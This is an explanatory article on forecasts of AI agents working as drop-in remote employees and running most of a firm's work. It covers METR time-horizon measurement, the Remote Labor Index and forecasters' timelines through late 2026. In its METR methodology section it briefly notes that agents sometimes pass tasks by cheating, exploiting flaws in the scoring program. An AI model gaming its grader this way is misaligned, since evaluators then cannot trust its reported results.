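# Forecasts of AI remote workers and the viability of companies staffed mostly by AI agents

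## What is a drop-in remote worker, and what is a firm run mostly by agents?

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a company could take on, brief and leave to work much as it would a new remote employee, without rebuilding its processes. A mostly-agent firm is a company in which such systems do most of the work, while a few people direct it and are accountable for it. Some forecasters expect both before 2030. Whether they are right depends on how long and how reliably an AI system can work alone, how much its work costs to produce and check, and what customers will pay for it.

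### Where the term comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, largely popularized the term "drop-in remote worker." He released the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). Its chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* describes an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like any new hire, messages colleagues on Slack and uses the company's own software. The agent can work alone on a big project and finish what would take a person weeks. Aschenbrenner expected such workers by 2027 and thought companies would find them far easier to integrate than earlier AI tools.

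The models of 2024 fell well short of this, and the chapter sets out three things they needed.

1. **Onboarding.** Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a clever new hire five minutes after arrival, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. People in that position become useful after a month or so. The proposed remedy was to let the model read a very large amount of company material before it starts.
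2. **Long work.** Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aschenbrenner supposed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, which makes a 40-hour week worth about 240,000 tokens. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred to good effect, the equivalent of a few minutes' thought. A project lasting months would take millions.
3. **Using a computer.** The agent has to join video calls, send email, read shared documents and operate ordinary applications as a person does.

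A system that works only after engineers spend six months connecting it to the company's databases does not meet this standard, however good its output.

### Agents and scaffolds

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. For example, it might open a spreadsheet, change it, check the result and choose the next step, whereas a simple chatbot stops after answering a question. The model only produces output, so it needs other software, called a scaffold, to act on that output. The scaffold also gives the model tools and memory, and runs it in a loop so that it can take one step after another.

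One example of a scaffold comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, helps run, in which agents attempt real freelance commissions. According to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the evaluators run each model inside a coding program that developers already use (Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's) and add a tool for operating a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The tool takes a screenshot, carries out the click or typing the model chooses, and takes another screenshot. Each project gets up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for the most expensive model. Because agents seldom find fault with their own work, a second agent plays a demanding client, and the first revises until the second approves the work or the budget runs out.

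The scaffold also provides part of an agent's memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks exceed it. In Codex, OpenAI's newer models can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows.

The scaffold clearly mattered by 2024. Aschenbrenner reports that on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and between 14% and 23% inside the scaffold of a product called Devin. A test score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, and a company that buys only one of them should not expect the same result.

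### Why remote work is the test case

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines remote work as work a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Because remote employees receive and hand over everything through a computer, an agent that can operate one has, in principle, the same access they do, without a robot body. Epoch AI thinks AI may take over much of this work before it reaches physical jobs, since robotics has progressed more slowly than language models.

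The standard estimate of how much work qualifies dates from April 2020, when economists wanted to know who could keep working through the pandemic. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, went through nearly 1,000 American occupations using survey answers about working conditions. Working outdoors every day, for instance, ruled an occupation out, as did hardly ever using email. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely at home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. The share was lower in poorer countries. The two economists regard 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

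Epoch AI later looked at tasks instead of whole jobs, using the model GPT-4o to label every task in the same government database of occupations. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of tasks as remote, close to the 37% figure for jobs, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18% had their top three. Epoch AI's explanation is that the pandemic lowered the standard for what counts as doing a job from home. For example, people put up with seeing doctors by video. The figures also use different units, since 37% is a share of jobs, which gives common occupations more weight, and 13% is a share of occupations.

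For agents, the lower figure deserves more attention than it usually gets. If four of an occupation's five main tasks are done on a computer and the fifth requires visiting a site, an agent can take over most of the work but can't replace the person, at least until someone redesigns the job. A fair guess is that agents could do a third of tasks without robots. The share of jobs they could fill outright, as employers now define them, is probably much smaller.

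### Task, project, job, firm

Forecasts of AI workers often treat four different achievements as one. Within a few paragraphs, Aschenbrenner moves from an agent that completes a long project to the automation of "all jobs that could be done remotely". The difference is easier to see in the case of a bookkeeper at a small practice that keeps the accounts of forty local businesses, one of them a café. This case favours agents because nearly all the work is done on a screen.

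**Doing a task.** The bookkeeper matches the café's March bank statement against its ledger and lists the entries that disagree. Somebody has already chosen the task and supplied the files, and there is a right answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents at this level. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is a set level, usually 50% or 80%.

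**Delivering a project.** At this level, the bookkeeper closes the café's books for the quarter. That means reconciling three accounts, sorting a box of scanned receipts, noticing that a supplier's invoice was entered twice, preparing the tax return and writing a summary the owner can follow. Nobody has divided the work into tasks, and a mistake in the first hour carries through to the return. The client accepts or rejects the work as a whole. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects of this kind. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 self-contained assignments from 23 freelance fields. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or roughly 25 hours and $580 each. The index's main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human evaluators find the agent's work at least as good as the paid professional's.

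**Filling a job.** A bookkeeper who looks after a café and other clients all year does most of that work without a written brief. The bookkeeper knows that the café's owner pays the flour supplier in cash, that a predecessor put the van lease in the wrong account, and which clients need three reminders before they send anything. The bookkeeper also has to decide which deadline takes priority when two conflict, and refuse when a client wants to claim a family holiday as a business trip. Freelance assignments leave out nearly all of this, because whoever commissions one has to write down what a stranger needs to know. An agent could therefore score very well on freelance assignments and still be a poor employee.

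When an agent replaces the bookkeeper at a firm with forty clients, the owner still has to find the clients, set the fees, sign the contracts, decide which clients to drop, and pay the penalty when a return is late. If copies of one model keep all forty sets of books, a flaw in the model can produce the same mistake in every set, a risk the firm would not face with several human bookkeepers.

Evidence about one of these does not settle the next, though they need not arrive in order. The practice could give agents the reconciliations for all forty clients and keep one person for the telephone calls and the awkward cases. Agents would then do most of the work without any single agent filling a job. A mostly-agent firm might therefore appear before a true drop-in worker does. An established company could also take on a few drop-in workers and remain an ordinary employer.

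### What agents can do in December 2026

The strongest agents can now operate everyday office software and complete many well-specified tasks, but they complete only a minority of whole projects. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing data, and producing spreadsheets and presentations to a company's template. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional workflows, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, also a test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for OpenAI's previous leading model. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November and scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to Rojas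 (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Early testers complained that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best agent that the Center for AI Safety had tested by July 2026. It matched the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the test's release less than a year earlier.

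OpenAI already makes something close to the drop-in claim when selling its agents. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, it promises that companies can use the model in their existing workflows "from day one", through the applications their people already use. The page also describes settings that make the agent wait for a person's approval before it does anything consequential, and controls over which websites and programs it may open. These precautions are sensible, but someone has to be available to give approval, and that person's time is part of the cost of using the agent.

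### The mostly-agent firm, and what would make it viable

The natural way to measure "most of the work" is by the hours people would otherwise have to put in. Suppose the forty clients need 400 hours of bookkeeping and administration a month. If agents take over 300 of those hours, and the remaining people spend their time directing and checking the work and dealing with clients, the practice is a mostly-agent firm.

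A bookkeeping practice whose staff use AI is not a firm run mostly by agents. Its bookkeepers may work twice as fast with an assistant that drafts letters and sorts receipts, but a bookkeeper still does the work on each set of books and keeps it going from month to month. Many companies fit this description, and a high rate of AI use among their staff is little evidence of whether agents could run them.

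A founder with no employees and a large income has not necessarily replaced a workforce with agents. If the founder sends the books to six freelancers, people are still doing that work, but they aren't on the payroll. Headcount and revenue per employee are therefore poor evidence that agents do a firm's work. A fair measure of human labor has to include contractors, outsourcing companies and the founder's own hours.

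A mostly-agent firm is viable when it covers all its costs at prices customers will pay. The costs include the models and the software around them, the time people spend briefing, checking and correcting agents, redone work, and the damage from uncaught errors. They also include everything an ordinary firm pays for, such as insurance and finding customers. Investors' money does not count as income, although it can keep an unviable firm open for years.

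The account can lose money even when the agents are cheap, because a person has to check their work. Suppose, using invented figures, that the café pays $300 a month and the agents cost $15. A qualified person spends three hours checking the books at $50 an hour, which adds $150. One month in twenty, an error slips through and costs $800 to fix, or $40 a month on average. The total is $205 before insurance, software and the cost of winning the client. If the checking takes five hours, the total rises to $305 and the account loses money. If a rival practice with the same agents offers the café a price of $200, matching it would mean a loss even with three hours of checking.

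## Who predicts AI remote workers, and by when?

The most aggressive forecasters think there is about a 50% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The most cautious expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Much of that gap is real disagreement, but some of it arises because they are predicting different events. Few give a date for a drop-in remote worker. Most predict when something else will arrive, such as AI that writes all of a company's software or does all of its research, and that could happen years before there is an AI bookkeeper.

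### What each forecast is about

Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast is the clearest about remote work, predicting drop-in workers by 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was vaguer in January 2025. He believed that in that year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Newport, *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*). A month later, Altman (2025) described agents that would eventually feel like "virtual co-workers". His example was a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, with a lot of human supervision. He gave no date for it, and an agent needing that much supervision would not be a drop-in worker.

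In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Greenblatt, 2025) examines this forecast in detail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier defined "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has every interface available to a person working virtually, including video, mouse and keyboard. A system that met this definition could probably fill almost any remote job.

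The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its story goes from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within the single year 2027. The chapter for July is called "The Cheap Remote Worker". The group's later forecasts use three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it.
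- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give this definition and the next.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

Only the last of these covers the bookkeeper's job. The first two are about a few companies whose staff know AI better than anyone and whose work is mostly code and experiments.

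OpenAI's targets are also about research. In an October 2025 post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces, Altman announced internal goals of an automated "research intern" and then "a true automated AI researcher", but added that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". The forecast discussed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is narrower still. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the best agent's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks.

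Other forecasts cover more than one occupation. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives separate dates for automating AI research and for AI that outperforms all humans at their jobs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now gives a date for AI that matches the best experts in every field. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a date for "full automation" in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted. Taken literally, that phrase includes physical work, so AI could fill most remote jobs well before Erdil's date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades. Their forecast is about how companies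 and institutions will use AI, regardless of what laboratories build.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date or probability | Revision or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Drop-in remote workers | By 2027 | Still open |
| Altman | January 2025 | First agents "join the workforce" and change companies' output | 2025 | Missed, except perhaps in programming |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Due within months |
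| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | During 2027 | The group moved its dates later, then earlier |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Over decades | Still open |
| Altman | October 2025 | Automated AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal |
| Altman | October 2025 | "True" automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI kept the date in September 2026 |
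| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Median mid-2028, as of April 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026 | Median 24 hours | Over 100 hours, as of March 2026 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | Up from about 15% |
| Greenblatt | 2026 | AI that beats all humans on the job | Median about 2033 | Still open |
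| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027, as of November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Still open |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | Earlier in 2026, put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away |
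| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Still open |

A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. For its November figures, the AI Futures Project assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

### Why forecasts shortened in November 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates forward within about a week, most of them mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

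The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

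A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. Capability depends on the computing power used in training and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, so these must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for progress as a whole to double. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
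2. Better algorithms come from labor and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of that computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor still.

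Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment and saw only the public version.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up, which is the most important step. Anthropic redacted those reasons, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that they could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw everything were unsure how to interpret it. I still wouldn't dismiss the finding, since METR took no payment and was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But it is weaker public evidence than the attention it received suggests.

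Lifland and colleagues nonetheless revised sharply five days later. They read METR's figures as meaning that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that by November at under 4%. Their new estimates for a Superhuman AI Researcher vary with the method:

- Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
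- Keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

Patel announced a change of mind on 13 November, based partly on evidence from METR and partly on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve high school competition problems, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can measure whether an idea improves a model and can try a great many ideas.

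The November forecasts are therefore not independent. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the speed-up, several of them are wrong for the same reason. The forecasts also provide little direct evidence about office work, because the measurements cover well-specified tasks at a company full of AI experts.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Altman's forecast for 2025 mostly failed. Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Agents also fell short on nearly all the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects that year. The forecast was more defensible for programming, which was Altman's example when he wrote in June 2025 that the year had brought "agents that can do real cognitive work". It is also hard to call the forecast an outright failure because it used the word "may". But outside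 software, there was little sign that agents were changing what companies produced.

Other industry leaders' predictions also missed their dates. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), Elon Musk said chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025, and Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of all software code by the end of that year. Neither had happened by mid-January 2026.

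By its own account, OpenAI did better with its research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, says the company reached the goal on time. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The intern also still needs direction. In OpenAI's data for the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The intern is useful to a researcher, but it could not be left to work unsupervised for a week.

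Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is nearly due, but AI meets only part of Amodei's definition. The definition includes proving unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI now does. It also includes doing what a person working virtually can do, and agents still fall short of that on most Remote Labor Index projects. In November 2025, Greenblatt expected the forecast to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. Greenblatt guessed that in early 2027 AI might be making research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. That guess already looks low if Cotra's arithmetic is even roughly right.

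*AI 2027* has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred, though the gap is smaller than many critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but the figure they published was unfavorable to it.

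Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue, according to the scoring on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence. The forecast for 2026 soon looked too low. When Cotra made it on 14 January, the best measured time horizon was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised that to 24 in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Still, the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the original forecast was no longer plausible and guessed that the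 horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

It may never be possible to score that second guess precisely. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities METR tracks were also getting harder to measure.

Greenblatt made a similar mistake about software tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected time horizons on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that they were around 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's.

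Recent forecasts of performance on well-specified software tasks in 2026 were too low, while recent forecasts of changes to jobs and whole companies were too early. A forecaster who corrects for only one of these errors will make the other worse. The record of forecasts about jobs and companies is more relevant to AI remote workers, although it covers only a few years and includes predictions by executives with a commercial interest.

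The forecast dates deserve little trust, because a forecaster's median can move by two years in less than a year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that forecasts shortened early in 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and lengthened again in the second half. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of late 2029 for an Automated Coder. Eleven months later, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

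### What divides the forecasters

The largest disagreement is about whether AI research will speed itself up. In the November debate, Erdil described a loop in which better AI makes better use of a fixed stock of computing power, which produces better AI, for many rounds before the gains run out. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Patel reports a similar split on whether such a loop will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, with Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think those odds are high enough to need a plan.

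Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, assesses the stages of that loop separately. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong new evidence that more capable AI supplies much more research labor, but weaker evidence that extra labor will keep producing progress if computing power for experiments does not grow to match. Anthropic's speed-up is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power blocks any gain from extra labor, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson therefore expects AI research to be automated sooner than he did before, but he is unsure whether a runaway loop will follow. Even without one, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

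This dispute matters for remote work because the short-timeline camp expects AI to take over AI research first. Kokotajlo expects AI to then quickly remove its remaining weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn something, so his forecast does not depend on today's agents getting steadily better at bookkeeping. On that view, weak results on freelance projects in 2026 are poor evidence against AI office workers in 2028. Patel holds a version of this position. In June 2025, he argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that it was hard to get normal human labor out of AI models, mainly because they lacked continual learning. In late November, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still said current AI is worse than people at almost everything and "can't be my video editor", but he has changed how soon he expects AI research to fix that.

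Greenblatt falls between the two camps. In an interview with Patel, he predicted that AI research would be fully automated around 2030 or 2031, and that AI would probably beat all humans on the job within a year of that.

The other disagreement is about how quickly companies will use what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades, mainly because organizations adopt new technology slowly, so a laboratory could reach the AI Futures Project's last milestone in 2027 without proving them wrong. Customers spent far more on AI than Cotra had expected, which is some evidence against very slow adoption. But a company can spend heavily on AI and keep all its staff. A forecast of what AI can do gives the earliest date agents could fill remote jobs, and they might not hold many of those jobs until much later.

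## How do forecasters get from doubling task lengths to a date?

A forecaster needs three numbers to turn the growth in task lengths into a date: the time horizon of today's best agents, how long that horizon takes to double, and the horizon at which an agent could do the job. METR measures the first two on software tasks. The forecaster has to choose the third, with far less evidence to guide the choice.

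### How METR measures a time horizon

From January 2026, METR's suite held 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

1. **Time human experts.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
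2. **Run agents on the same tasks.** An agent usually gets six separate runs at each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which it passed by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.
3. **Fit a curve.** For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The formula amounts to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. METR adjusts h and β until the curve matches the agent's results as closely as possible.
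4. **Read off the 50% point.** When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
5. **Fit a line through successive models.** METR plots the horizon of each record-setting model against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height. The slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time.

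Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The agent's predicted chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop beyond the horizon.

On a given task near its horizon, a model often succeeds every time or fails every time, rather than having an even chance on each attempt. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern in METR's data on 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were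 independent.

The human times are the weakest input. METR paid people extra for speed or success, and in the original study an attempt failed if it ran past eight hours, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The calculation doesn't include the agent's running time, which is typically several times shorter than a person's on tasks the agent completes.

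### From seven months to 3.6

METR published its first results in March 2025, using 170 tasks and models going back to GPT-2, released in 2019. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

Progress sped up during 2025, though less than some people had thought possible. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, down from 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, was far below that.

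In January 2026, METR revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. This raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. Part of this apparent speed-up came from changing the test, since the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same.

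The doubling time in the revised data also depends heavily on the year the trend line starts. It is 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. A forecaster who believes the trend changed when companies began training models to reason will prefer a later start, though that leaves fewer models to fit the line to.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. He or she argued that companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, and that further scaling would become harder once this training took a sizable share of their computing budgets.

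By May 2026, METR's task suite could no longer measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had few tasks that long, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

Kinniment and colleagues released METR's next update on 20 November. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown had not arrived.

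A working week is about 40 hours. That already exceeds the 24 hours Cotra predicted in January for the end of 2026, but it is far below the 100 hours Cotra guessed in March. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, and METR acknowledges that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

#### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also tested models on work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR staff scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

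On the first task, METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal also reports that none was good enough to use, but adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The rating and the rejection are consistent if a design can be above the bar and still not be worth running. On that reading, models have improved a good deal at this task without yet producing an evaluation METR would use.

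These results don't give forecasters a trend to extend. There are only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is much harder to study and especially to quantify. The 3.6-month figure describes work with checkable answers. Epoch AI found a similar limit in other data in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error.

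### Working out the date

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D),

where H₀ is the starting horizon and D is the doubling time in months. Rearranging gives the wait for any target horizon H:

t = D × log₂(H/H₀).

The longest horizon that METR considered reliable in May 2026 was 16 hours. From that start, a target of one working month, or 167 hours, is 10.4 times as long, which is about 3.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take 12 months. A target of one working year, or 2,000 hours, is 125 times the start, or about seven doublings, and would take 25 months.

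The November update allows the extrapolation to start later, from GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Its horizon is about a working week, which the table treats as 40 hours.

| Start | Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 7 months | 24 months: May 2028 | 49 months: June 2030 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 4.3 months | 15 months: August 2027 | 30 months: November 2028 |
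| 16 hours, May 2026 | 3.6 months | 12 months: May 2027 | 25 months: June 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 months | 14 months: November 2027 | 40 months: January 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 4.3 months | 9 months: June 2027 | 24 months: September 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months: April 2027 | 20 months: May 2028 |

The newer start brings the dates forward by only one to six months. Going from 16 to 40 hours in four months would mean a doubling every three months, but the two starting points alone don't establish a trend, because 16 hours was the most METR could measure in May and the best model may already have been above it.

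*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a range of 2027 to 2031 for when agents will handle month-long expert tasks. All the table's dates for tasks that take a working month fall in the first two years of that range.

#### Which of the three numbers matters most

An error in measuring today's horizon has little effect on the forecast dates. If the true horizon is half the measured one, every date moves later by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months on the fast trend and seven months on the slow one.

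The doubling time matters more, especially for distant targets. With the May start, a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays a working-year horizon by about two years. Even a single estimate has substantial statistical uncertainty. METR's January figure of 131 days had a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the wait for a working-year horizon between 24 and 37 months.

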